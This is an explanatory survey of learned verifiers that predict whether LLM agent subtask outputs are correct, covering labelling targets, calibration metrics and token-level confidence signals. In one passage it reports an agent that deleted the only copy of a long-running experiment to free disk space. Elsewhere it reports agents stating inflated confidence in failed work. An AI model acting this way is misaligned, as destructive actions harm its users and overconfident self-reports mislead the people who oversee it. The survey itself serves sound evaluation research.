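# Learned verifiers that predict whether a language model agent's subtask output is correct

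## Agents, subtasks and learned verifiers

A learned verifier is a model that estimates how likely it is that another model's output is correct. It learns from earlier outputs that people or programs have already labeled as correct or incorrect. Here, the outputs come from agents, which are systems built on a large language model that pursue a task through several steps, often with tools such as a search engine, a calculator or a code interpreter. In many agents, a planner, usually a language model itself, breaks the task into subtasks, each with its own inputs and an expected output, and passes each one to an executor, the model or sub-agent that carries it out. The system can use the verifier's estimate to decide whether to accept the executor's output, have the executor try again, or escalate to a stronger model or a person. It needs the estimate because executors make mistakes and it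 has no right answer to compare their output against.

### The duck-egg plan

Sung, Kim and Zhang (2025), in *VeriLA*, print a plan for a school arithmetic problem that is small enough to follow by hand. A woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three for breakfast, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest at $2 each. How much does she make per day? The planner splits the question into four subtasks:

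1. Identify operands: list the eggs laid, the eggs eaten, the eggs baked and the price (16, 3, 4 and $2).
2. Subtract the eggs eaten from the eggs laid (13).
3. Subtract the eggs baked from what remains (9).
4. Multiply the eggs left for sale by the price ($18).

The plan is a directed graph, with an arrow from one subtask to another wherever the second needs the first one's output. This plan has five arrows, which run from subtask 1 to each of the other three, from 2 to 3, and from 3 to 4. No arrow leads back to an earlier subtask, so the executors can work through the plan in order.

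Agents leave a record as they work, called a trajectory. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) writes it as a sequence (o₀, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …), where o₀ is the user's request, each a is an action, and each later o is the observation that follows that action. In the duck egg example, o₀ is the question, a₁ is the work on the first subtask, and o₁ is the four numbers that it returns. The sequence continues in this way until the $18 answer.

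Suppose the executor of the first subtraction returns 12 instead of 13. The next executor receives 12 and 4 and returns 8, and the last one multiplies 8 by $2 and returns $16. Both later executors did their arithmetic correctly, but the answer is still wrong. Somebody who checks only the $16 can tell that the plan failed, but not where. A mistake in subtask 1 can do more damage because all the other subtasks depend on its output. Small error rates also compound. If each of the four outputs had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, all four would be right only about 81% of the time.

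Current models can solve the duck-egg problem without a plan. It comes from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI's o3 model, working as a single agent with tools, solved 95.6% of the GSM8K problems they gave it. Their experiments also show that dividing the work can lower accuracy. A single agent running on a small model, GPT-4o mini, solved 90.0%, but when a stronger planner split the problems among GPT-4o mini executors and nothing checked their outputs, the share fell to 57.2%. A general-purpose checking agent after each subtask brought it back to 87.0%, and checks that the planner wrote for each subtask raised it to 93.6%. The systems with checks could also retry failed subtasks and revise the plan, so the improvement can't be attributed to the checks alone. Xu and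 colleagues trace many failures to the handover between executors rather than the reasoning. For example, a subtask fails if its executor returns "thirteen eggs left over" when the next one expects the number 13.

### What a learned verifier estimates

Write Y = 1 if an output is correct and Y = 0 if it is not, and let x stand for the features, the measurable facts about the output that the verifier receives. A learned verifier is then a function f, fitted to labelled examples, such that

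f(x) ≈ P(Y = 1 | x).

*The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) calls a learned verifier a confidence estimator, meaning an auxiliary model that estimates the probability that another model's output is correct. Learned verifiers are also called critics, calibrators or correctness models.

Suppose the executor wrongly gives 12 for 16 − 3. It gave its tokens (the words and fragments of words it writes) an average probability of 0.91, only one of five repeated attempts also produced 12, and a judge model scored the output 0.3. The verifier has learned from past outputs how often those with similar features were correct. It returns that share, perhaps 0.2, without redoing the subtraction.

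The estimate therefore describes a group of similar outputs. The 12 is wrong, but if the features are too crude to separate it from a correct 13, both get the same score. The estimate also depends on which outputs the verifier was trained on, so a change of task or executor may invalidate it. It depends, too, on what Y stands for. In *VeriLA*, Y is the label for a single subtask. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) instead uses the probability that the whole episode will succeed as the target at every step. It argues that a long task allows many valid paths, which makes the correctness of one step ill-defined. For the duck eggs, the two targets are nearly the same. They can differ in a system that retries, because a later attempt may correct a wrong intermediate value.

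Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by its final answer alone, and trained a separate model to output the probability that a solution is correct. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict, before writing any answer, whether they would get a question right. The models could partly do this on new kinds of task, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated there.

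### Tests, judges, self-checks and reward models

Several other devices also pass judgement on an agent's output, and the literature uses "verifier" for nearly all of them.

An executable test is code that runs against the output. For the first subtraction, one line of Python can subtract the two inputs and compare the result with the output. The planner that Xu and colleagues built writes such checks along with the plan, and a subtask fails if any of its checks fails. The verdict is repeatable and needs no training data, but correctness has to be expressible as code. For "identify operands", a line of Python can confirm that four named numbers came back, but not easily that the 3 belongs to breakfast and the 4 to the muffins. Tests can also be wrong. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models write tests for 222 agent tasks, and the tests rejected invalid solutions more reliably than they accepted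 valid ones. Most of the false rejections examined came from tests that accepted no solution at all, so some of the invalid solutions were rejected only because the test rejected everything.

A prompted judge is a language model that receives the output, usually with some criteria, and returns a score. The judge isn't fitted to labelled outputs, so a score of 0.8 need not mean an 80% chance of success. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, report that these judges often do worse on reasoning benchmarks than models trained as verifiers. A prompted judge can easily be combined with a learned verifier, however. Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, had a judge rate each step of a medical diagnosis against clinical guidelines. Their learned verifier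 is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features based on those ratings into a probability and was fitted to diagnoses already known to be right or wrong.

An executor can also check its own work. Kadavath and colleagues showed models their own answers and asked for the probability that each was true. With a few worked examples in the prompt, these probabilities were well calibrated on short questions, arithmetic and small programs. Agents have been less well calibrated. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded on only 22% of their tasks. A verifier trained on labels can learn to lower the average prediction to 22%, but the predictions help it identify bad outputs only if they tend to be lower when the agent fails.

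Subtask verifiers most closely resemble reward models. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) defines an outcome reward model as one that predicts the probability that a finished piece of work gives a correct answer, and a process reward model as one that scores each step of the reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier was an outcome reward model. Zhang and colleagues class both types as learned verifiers, which is reasonable wherever the score estimates a probability of correctness. Subtask verifiers differ from reward models mostly in what they score and how the score is used. An outcome reward model would give the duck-egg solution one score, for its answer of $16. A process reward model would score successive steps, typically lines of reasoning that a single model wrote. A subtask verifier scores four outputs, and the plan has fixed the inputs and expected form of each.

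Developers mostly build reward models to rank candidates or to supply the reward in further training. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared reward models by how well they picked one solution out of 500, and those trained on steps clearly beat those trained on outcomes. Ranking does not require well-calibrated probabilities. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) describe two trained verifiers for software agents that were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points, although one had about three times the calibration error of the other. A system with only one output has nothing to rank, so it needs a score that corresponds to a success rate, or at least a cut-off tuned on labelled outputs.

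Some recent verifiers gather evidence instead of producing a single score. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), several language model agents extract claims from a finished run, carry out checks in the environment it left behind and record the evidence. A fixed rule then converts that evidence into a grade ranging from "refuted" to "verified". On 36 command-line tasks where some of five attempts had passed and others had failed, the system ranked a passing attempt first in 30 cases, compared with 24 for a prompted scorer using the same model. Ties for first place counted as successes, which may inflate the result for a method with so few grades. The system needs no task-specific training and a person can audit its reasons, but it does not return a probability.

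### Four measures on ten outputs

Suppose a verifier has scored ten outputs, A to J, and people have labelled them 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Six are correct, so the base rate is 0.6.

| Output | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

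Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct at a given threshold. If the system accepts every output that scores above 0.5, it accepts A to G and decides correctly on seven of the ten outputs, so its accuracy is 0.7. D and G are false acceptances (incorrect outputs that it accepts), and H is a false alarm (a correct output that it rejects). If the threshold rises to 0.7, the system makes one false acceptance, D, and two false alarms, F and H. Its accuracy is still 0.7 because accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, even when one does more harm than the other.

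AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. You draw one correct and one incorrect output at random and bet that the correct one has the higher score. AUROC is how often you win, with a tie counting as half a win. Six correct and four incorrect outputs make 24 pairs. A, B and C each beat all four incorrect outputs, E and F beat three each, and H beats two, which gives 20 wins out of 24, or 0.83. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving all ten would leave the AUROC unchanged but make the scores meaningless as probabilities.

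Expected calibration error (ECE) tests the probabilities themselves. One sorts the outputs into bins by score, takes the gap between the mean score and the success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of outputs in it:

ECE = Σ (outputs in bin ÷ all outputs) × |success rate in bin − mean score in bin|

With three bins of equal width, I and J fall into the lowest. Their mean score is 0.225 and neither is correct, a gap of 0.225. F, G and H average 0.517 and two of the three are correct, a gap of 0.15. The top five average 0.88 and four are correct, a gap of 0.08. The ECE is the weighted sum of these gaps, 0.2 × 0.225 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.13. With two bins, the same scores give 0.07, so a reported ECE means little without its binning. Kadavath and colleagues always use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions in each.

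The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the verifier's score and the label, so lower is better. Output A contributes (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025, and D contributes (0.85 − 0)² = 0.7225. The ten terms sum to 1.72, which gives a Brier score of 0.172. D alone accounts for more than two fifths of the total because squaring gives confident mistakes a large weight. Poor calibration and poor separation of right from wrong outputs both raise the Brier score.

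A verifier that ignores its input and always returns 0.6 would put all ten outputs in one bin, with a mean score of 0.6 and a success rate of 0.6. The gap is zero, so the ECE is zero and calibration is perfect. But all 24 pairs are ties, each worth half a win, so the AUROC is 12 ÷ 24 = 0.5, which is chance level. The same result holds for any base rate, as long as the constant matches the success rate of the outputs under test. Subramani and colleagues contrast this case with its opposite, an estimator that gives every correct output 0.75 and every incorrect one 0.25. The original verifier and these two estimators compare as follows on the ten outputs.

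| Verifier | Accuracy (threshold 0.5) | AUROC | ECE (three bins) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores in the example | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.172 |
| Always 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.240 |
| 0.75 if correct, 0.25 if not | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.063 |

By ECE alone, the useless verifier comes first and the one that never confuses a right output with a wrong one comes last.

A real verifier can perform almost the same as one that always predicts the average success rate. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, predicted whether an agent running on DeepSeek-Coder would solve interactive Python tasks, of which it solved 35.6%. An estimate calibrated from the model's token probabilities had a near-perfect ECE of 0.002 but an AUROC of only 0.520. Its Brier score was 0.230, slightly worse than the 0.229 obtained by predicting 0.356 every time. A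 second estimate, drawn from the model's internal activations, had a higher ECE of 0.040, but its AUROC was 0.784 and its Brier score 0.179, so it is the only one of the two that could help an agent decide which outputs to accept.

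## What makes a subtask output correct

A verifier learns whatever its labels record, so its developers must first decide what counts as a correct output. There are three main options:

1. An output is correct given its inputs if it is a right result for what the executor received, even if those inputs were wrong.
2. It is acceptable if it meets the criteria that a person or a planner has set for the subtask, which may cover format as well as content.
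3. It leads to success if the system goes on to complete the whole task.

### Four hard cases

When every executor in the duck-egg plan does its work properly, the three targets agree. They come apart in cases like these:

| Case | Correct given its inputs? | Acceptable? | Leads to success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtask 3 receives 12 instead of 13, subtracts 4 and returns 8 | Yes | Yes, if the criteria cover only the subtraction and the format | No, unless a later step repairs it |
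| Subtask 2 returns "thirteen eggs left over" | Yes | No, if the criteria demand a number | Depends on what reads it next |
| Subtask 2 returns 12, but the executor of subtask 3 notices and uses 13 | No | No, if the criteria cover the arithmetic | Yes |
| Subtask 1 swaps the eggs eaten and the eggs baked | No | Yes, if the criteria ask only for four named numbers | Yes, because 16 − 4 − 3 is also 9 |

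In the example, subtask 3 correctly subtracts 4 from 12, but the 12 is wrong. Running subtask 3 again would only produce another 8, so a system that decides what to redo needs the 12, not the 8, to be labeled as the error. The executor of subtask 3 might still have caught the mistake. *Of Errors and Echoes* (2026), which is about assigning responsibility within an agent's run, distinguishes a missed correction from an inherited consequence. An agent misses a correction if it could see the discrepancy and had a permitted way to respond. The plan has an arrow from subtask 1 to subtask 3, so the executor may have the whole list of numbers and be able to see that 16 − 3 is not 12. If it receives only the 12 and the 4, its 8 is an inherited consequence.

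Published datasets label this case in opposite ways. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of 2,518 agent runs on software, terminal and bioinformatics tasks, counts a step as an error only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also marks every later step that depends on a mistake as incorrect, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. The 8 is therefore correct under the first rule and incorrect under the second. A verifier trained on the first kind of label learns to predict whether the executor did its job, while one trained on the second learns to predict something closer to whether the value is safe to pass on.

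An output in the wrong format, such as "thirteen" instead of 13, does harm only if the next executor can't read it. Written criteria settle in advance which formats are acceptable, but someone still has to interpret them. For example, Sung and colleagues specify that their "add" executor must return a number or a date, but in their own illustration, the output "9 apples" gets full marks for format.

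Agents often repair their mistakes. In Rahman and colleagues' data, they still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs where they had made one. *My FAULT* (2026) gives a 19-step example in which an agent must put a hot tomato on a side table. The agent makes three failed attempts to heat the tomato before it is able to, later assumes that the tomato is hot, examines it, finds it cold, heats it and finishes the task. An automatic diagnosis of the run put about 89% of the blame on the three failed attempts, but also a tenth on the examination that showed the tomato was cold.

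An agent can also cause damage during a run that is scored as successful. In Rahman and colleagues' study, one agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the benchmark still scored the run as solved.

### Pass conditions written by the planner

In Xu and colleagues' VeriMAP system, the planner defines what output is acceptable for each subtask. It names the variables that the executor must return and writes the conditions they must meet. Some conditions are Python tests, and others are plain-language instructions for a verifier model, which suit questions of meaning that are hard to check with code. The planner wrote an average of 6.39 Python conditions and 1.46 plain-language ones per GSM8K problem. For questions that required searching several news articles, almost all the conditions it wrote were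 in plain language.

If any condition fails, the executor tries again with the error message or the verifier model's explanation. After three failed attempts, the planner makes a new plan and execution starts over.

The executors never see the original question, so the conditions have to carry whatever part of it matters for their subtask. Xu and colleagues show this on an olympiad problem, which asks if there is a real x that never solves the equation

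(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0,

whatever the value of a. The executor proposed 2 and −2. Setting x = 2 makes the left side 16 for every a, so 2 is a valid answer. But x = −2 makes it 0 for every a, so −2 always solves the equation. A general-purpose checker that saw only the latest step accepted both numbers. The planner's Python condition, which had the original equation to work with, rejected −2, and the executor corrected its answer.

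The quality of these conditions depends on the planner. On GSM8K, they passed wrong results in 6.4% of cases, compared with 12.8% for a general-purpose checker. On the olympiad problems, they did so in 55.4% of cases. Strict conditions also reject correct results. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, this happened in 18.57% of cases, compared with 0.68% for the general-purpose checker. Some of the false passes are due to the retry loop. A wrong output that fails gets another attempt, so most of the wrong outputs that remain at the end are ones that passed. VeriMAP got 6.4% of the GSM8K problems wrong, the same as its rate of false passes, which suggests that its conditions had passed all of those wrong answers.

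### Process and outcome in the Universal Verifier

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, which judges agents that operate websites by clicking and typing. The verifier returns separate verdicts on how well an agent worked and on what it achieved. It is a pipeline of prompted models, not a learned verifier, but developers can use its verdicts as labels.

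A model first writes a list of criteria from the task alone. An earlier version wrote the criteria and scored the run in a single call, and it tailored the criteria to what the agent had done. The pipeline then finds the screenshots most relevant to each criterion and awards points. The process score is the points earned divided by the points available, counting only criteria that apply. The outcome is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

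The two verdicts differ mainly when something on the website blocks the agent. If an agent finds the right product, meets a login wall and reports it clearly, it gets full marks for process but fails on outcome. The verifier deducts process points for an avoidable mistake, but only once. In one run, an agent had to find the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands had the longest surname. It wrongly chose Timberlake over Kirkpatrick, then looked up Timberlake's net worth. The verifier deducted points for the choice of surname but not for the lookup. Rahman and colleagues' rule would treat the 8 in the duck-egg plan the same way.

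Rosset and colleagues measured agreement with human labels by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On 140 runs that the company's annotators labelled, the verifier's kappa with them was 0.64 for outcome and 0.59 for process. On 106 runs that outside annotators labelled, it was 0.58 for outcome and 0.43 for process. Pairs of these outside annotators had kappas with each other of 0.53 to 0.57 for outcome and 0.36 to 0.45 for process. From this, Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other.

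That conclusion is too favorable to the verifier for outcomes on the outside set. The 0.58 comes from labels that the annotators gave after reading the verifier's verdict and reasoning. The verifier's kappa against their earlier labels was 0.39, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.57 at that stage. Reading the verdict led them to change 34 outcome labels, 31 from success to failure. Some of these changes corrected real oversights. For example, one agent had filtered a list of used Porsches properly but missed a cheaper car still on the page. Other changes may reflect deference to the verifier, and the study can't separate the two.

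When judging outcomes, the verifier accepted 1% of the failed runs in the company's set and 8% in the outside set, but rejected nearly a third of the successful runs in both. That suits filtering training data, where including a bad example may do more harm than losing a good one. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses the verifier to filter training data for a web agent, but relies on its process score. Runs on live websites were kept only if that score was at least 0.8 and two further checks passed. A run that was conducted well but blocked by a login wall could therefore meet the process threshold.

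### Where labels come from

Human annotators can label any of the three targets, but the work is slow and they don't always agree. Fan and colleagues had two experts label each of 8,509 steps. The experts agreed on 89.1% of them, with a kappa of 0.767, which implies that they would have agreed on about 53% by chance. Rahman and colleagues report a kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step contained the first one. The crowdworkers who labelled subtasks for VeriLA reached only 0.41 on a related measure.

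High agreement shows that annotators applied the same rule, but a different rule can change the labels. Fan and colleagues chose their rule partly because it reduced ambiguity. Rosset and colleagues rechecked 30 web runs that another benchmark's annotators had marked as successful, and judged eight to be failures under their own guidelines. Some labels also depend on what happened later in the run. The annotators for *AgentRx* (2026) first marked every failure in a run, then picked the earliest one from which the agent did not recover. *Failure as a Process* (2026) notes that "unrecoverable" in its data means only that nobody saw the agent recover from the error.

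Reference answers take less work. Awadallah and colleagues built simulated websites and stored an answer for each task that only requires looking something up. For tasks that change data, they compare the database before and after the run and use a judge model to check whether the difference is the intended one.

The reference answer can be wrong. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence generated thousands of science tasks with automatic checkers. When no agent solved a task in four attempts, the reference solution and the checker often shared a mistake, so the checker rejected every correct answer and made the task look usefully hard. The team now trusts a zero score only after an independent check substitutes the expected answer into the original problem. Checkers can also reject a correct answer because of its format, so the team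 has them compare numbers by value and ignore order where it doesn't matter.

Subtasks pose a more basic difficulty because reference answers usually cover only the end of the task. The GSM8K solution to the duck-egg problem computes 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 and then 9 × 2 = 18. It doesn't include the 13 that subtask 2 should return, so a judge would have to calculate it.

Repeated continuations give a label for whether an output leads to success. The developer saves the state just after the output, lets the agent finish the task several times from there and records the results. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, write the target as Q(s, a), the expected success of the task after the agent takes action a in state s. In the common method that they describe, the label is 1 if any continuation succeeds. This is generous to bad outputs. If each of N continuations succeeds with probability p,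 the chance of a positive label is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If a subtask output is labeled correct when at least one continuation from it succeeds, an output whose continuations each succeed with probability p = 0.2 has an 83% chance of being labeled correct after eight continuations. Using the share of successes as the label removes this bias but leaves a lot of noise. With p = 0.5 and eight continuations, the standard error is about 0.18.

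The label also depends on which model does the continuing. A strong model may notice that 12 is wrong and recover, while a weak one may fail even from a correct 13. The method also requires many runs, since eight continuations from every step of a 30-step run means 240 further partial runs. Xi and colleagues reduce this number by building their labels partly from the reward model's own successive predictions, but this lets the model's errors into its training data. Some actions rule the method out because, as *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out, an agent can't go back to the moment before it sent an email or deleted a file. Simulated websites with a database that resets avoid this problem, but only for tasks that somebody has simulated.

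The easiest way to label a subtask output is to copy the label of the whole task. The K2 Team did this for a coding agent that could hand a bounded piece of work to a child agent. Working in a fresh session, the child investigated a question about the code or implemented one change, then sent back a report. Automatic tests then checked the parent's finished work. The team kept 2,133 child sessions: 1,349 from runs that passed the tests, which it labelled correct, and 784 from the other runs. The team states that nobody judged the children's work independently.

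Labels based on whether the parent agent passes the tests can be wrong in both directions. The parent was instructed to verify important details in a child agent's report before relying on them. If it caught a bad report and still passed the tests, that report is labelled correct. If the child did its part well but the parent failed for another reason, the good report gets the negative label. The K2 Team used these labels for training data, where sessions labelled correct could contain longer runs of tool errors. A verifier trained on the labels would learn to predict the parent's success, which may be a poor measure of the child's work.

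Fan and colleagues' step labels give a rough idea of how often labels copied from a run's outcome to its steps would be wrong, although their steps are not child-agent reports. Depending on the benchmark, 25.5% to 64.3% of the steps in failed runs were correct, and 3.8% to 14.0% of the steps in successful runs were incorrect. A copied "incorrect" label is therefore much more likely to be wrong than a copied "correct" label. The gap is probably wider for a verifier that should judge each output given its inputs, because Fan and colleagues count steps that merely depend on an earlier mistake as incorrect. In the duck-egg run that ends at $16, all four outputs would be labeled "incorrect", although three of them were correct given their inputs.

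Copied labels can also make a weak executor look good because it often works alongside strong ones. *BOAD* (2025), a method for choosing sub-agents for software tasks, calls this the "free-rider" problem and instead gives credit for steps that helped, even in runs that failed. This requires identifying those steps, which automatic methods do poorly. According to *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026), methods that read the full record of a failed run find the decisive step only about a third of the time. The best of the six judge models that Rahman and colleagues tested, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, found the first mistake in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of terminal runs.

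### Judging an output before the task ends

Xi and colleagues argue, as does *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, that a single action isn't clearly correct or incorrect. An agent that clicks the wrong link can press the back button and lose almost nothing. An agent that leaves a page to log in seems to move away from its goal of posting a comment, but it can't post without logging in. On this view, an action should be judged only by whether it makes success more likely. Even the duck-egg problem can be solved in more than one way, since a planner could add 3 and 4 first and then subtract 7 from 16.

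A planner can't wait for the final outcome to judge a subtask's output. VeriMAP, for example, has to decide after each subtask whether to pass the output on. If a subtraction returns 12 instead of 13, the error is easiest to fix before two more executors have used it. A verifier can predict at that point whether the whole task will succeed, but that prediction depends on both the quality of the output and the difficulty of the remaining subtasks. If the executor of a later subtask is bad at multiplication, a correct 13 gets a low score, and repeating the subtraction won't raise it.

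Xi and colleagues partly solve this by also training their model on the change in expected success from one step to the next. Suppose the chance of success is 0.8 before subtask 2. If the executor returns 12 and the chance falls to 0.1, the change is −0.7, but if it returns 13 and the chance stays at 0.8, the change is zero, no matter how weak the later executors are. This change is close to a measure of whether the output itself is correct, but it still depends on the agent that finishes the task.

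The objection that a task can be solved by many paths is also weaker for subtasks than for clicks. By the time an executor starts work, the planner has chosen a path, and "subtract 3 from 16" has one right answer whatever other plans exist. Even for less structured steps, Rahman and colleagues' annotators mostly agreed on where a run first went wrong, which suggests that correctness at a single step is meaningful. Their definition allows for multiple paths, because a step counts as an error only if it leads away from every path that could still solve the task. A detour to log in is therefore not an error. Fan and colleagues use a neutral label for exploratory steps that neither help nor harm.

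An open-ended subtask has no single correct output. For example, a child agent asked to find out how part of a codebase behaves could write many different reports that would all serve the parent agent. Labeling a report as correct or incorrect therefore has to rely on stated criteria or on what the parent manages to do with the report.

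## Confidence signals from the executor itself

A learned verifier needs features that are available before anyone knows whether the output is correct. The easiest to obtain come from the executor. As it writes, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a developer can record these probabilities or the internal calculations behind them. The developer can also ask the executor how confident it is.

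### Six signals and their formulas

For an output of N tokens, pᵢ is the probability that the executor gave to the i-th token, given its input and the tokens it had already written. qᵢ(v) is the probability that it gave to candidate token v at that position.

| Signal | Formula | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | (1/N) Σ pᵢ | Probabilities of the written tokens |
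| Sequence log-probability | Σ ln pᵢ | Probabilities of the written tokens |
| Mean token entropy | (1/N) Σ Hᵢ, where Hᵢ = −Σᵥ qᵢ(v) ln qᵢ(v) | Probabilities of the alternatives too |
| Probability of "yes" | q(yes) ÷ (q(yes) + q(no)) | A second call to the executor, with token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | Percentage written ÷ 100 | Text only |
| Linear probe | σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) | Hidden states, which usually means the model's weights, and labelled outputs |

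Entropy is zero when the executor puts all its probability on one token, and it rises as the probability spreads over more candidates. Many hosted models return probabilities for only the few most likely candidates, or for none. Sung and colleagues used executors that ran on GPT-4o. They rescaled the top candidates' probabilities to sum to 1 and computed entropy from the result.

To get the probability of "yes", the developer shows the executor its own output, asks whether it is right, and measures the probability that it replies "yes". Kadavath and colleagues did this with the word "True". Stated confidence is a number that the executor writes, such as "85%", so it works with any model that returns text. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes as input the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token.

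### A wrong digit in a ten-token answer

Suppose the executor of the first duck-egg subtraction writes "There are now 12 eggs left after breakfast." The sentence has ten tokens if each word, each digit and the full stop count as one. For the second digit, the executor assigned a probability of 0.75 to 3, 0.20 to 2 and 0.05 to 4. Executors often choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so one will sometimes write the 2. Suppose each of the other nine tokens had a probability of 0.99, with the remaining 0.01 on a single alternative.

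The mean token probability is (9 × 0.99 + 0.20) ÷ 10 = 0.911. The sequence log-probability is 9 × ln 0.99 + ln 0.20 = −1.70. Entropy is 0.69 at the wrong digit and 0.056 everywhere else, which averages 0.119. Here are the same signals for the correct sentence, in which the executor happened to draw the 3:

| Signal | "12" (wrong) | "13" (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | 0.911 | 0.966 |
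| Sequence log-probability | −1.70 | −0.38 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.20 | 0.75 |

The executor gave its wrong digit a probability of only 0.2, but the mean is still above 0.9 because the output also contains nine easy tokens. A correct sentence with slightly unusual wording would get the same mean if every token had a probability of 0.911. In longer outputs, the wrong digit lowers the mean even less. If it appeared in a report of 100 tokens, the mean would be 0.982, higher than the mean for the short correct answer.

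Sequence log-probability doesn't dilute the digit, but it falls with every token the executor adds. A correct report of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, has a sequence log-probability of −2.01, so it scores lower than the wrong sentence. Dividing by the number of tokens removes the effect of length but dilutes the digit again.

Entropy can't distinguish the two sentences, because it measures how probability was spread over the possible tokens, not how probable the chosen token was. It does show that the second digit was uncertain, which may be enough reason to redo the subtraction. A developer could also look only at the lowest token probability, or only at the probabilities of the tokens that state the answer. But the lowest probability often falls on a harmless choice of words, and the answer tokens are easy to find when the output is a number but hard to find when it is a report.

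### Wording, false premises and tool errors

Token probabilities measure uncertainty about the next token, which may have little to do with the facts. An executor that is certain that the answer is 13 might still be unsure whether to begin with "There are", "After breakfast" or "She has". Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a model can be confident of the answer while spreading its probability over many next tokens, and that it can also be sure of each token while the question that matters for the task remains unresolved.

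The probabilities are also conditional on the input. If subtask 3 receives 12 instead of 13, its executor will probably write the 8 with a probability close to 1. Similarly, if a price lookup returns last year's $3 instead of $2 without reporting an error, the executor copies the 3 from its input with high probability. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) describes agents that confidently call outdated or invalid tools and then wrongly assume that the call worked. A high probability for the 8 is appropriate if the label is correctness given the inputs, but not if it is the success of the whole task.

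The probability or entropy of a tool call can't be computed when the model fails to make one. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) scored 4,147 steps by three small models on simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. In 311 of these steps, the model should have called a tool but didn't.

When the agent made a call, the token signals predicted fairly well whether it was correct. In runs without an attack on the agent, the mean entropy of the call's tokens separated wrong calls from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.80, depending on the model. Mean log-probability did about equally well. Mammen and colleagues got a much lower AUROC, 0.520, when they used token probabilities to predict whether an agent would solve a whole programming task. The studies used different models and tasks, but one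 likely reason for the gap is that a tool call is short and Bhandari and Lingthep compared it directly with a reference call. The success of a whole task also depends on events that the executor's tokens can't reflect.

### Stated confidence and overconfidence

Kaddour and colleagues tested stated confidence on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of changes to real software that span about four files on average. After one agent wrote a patch, a second agent built on the same model estimated the probability that the patch was correct. The second agent could read the patched code but not run the tests. Other agents made estimates before any work started or partway through it.

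| Model | Tasks solved | Mean estimate after the work | ECE after | AUROC after | AUROC before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were badly overconfident. Across all models and methods, 62% of estimates for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of estimates for solved tasks were below 0.3. Better models have since been released, and they may be less overconfident.

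For a learned verifier, the low AUROC is a bigger problem than the overconfidence. When Kaddour and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to GPT's estimates, the ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01, but this kind of rescaling leaves the AUROC at 0.58. The rescaled estimate is therefore little help in deciding which patch to accept, much like the verifier that always returned 0.6.

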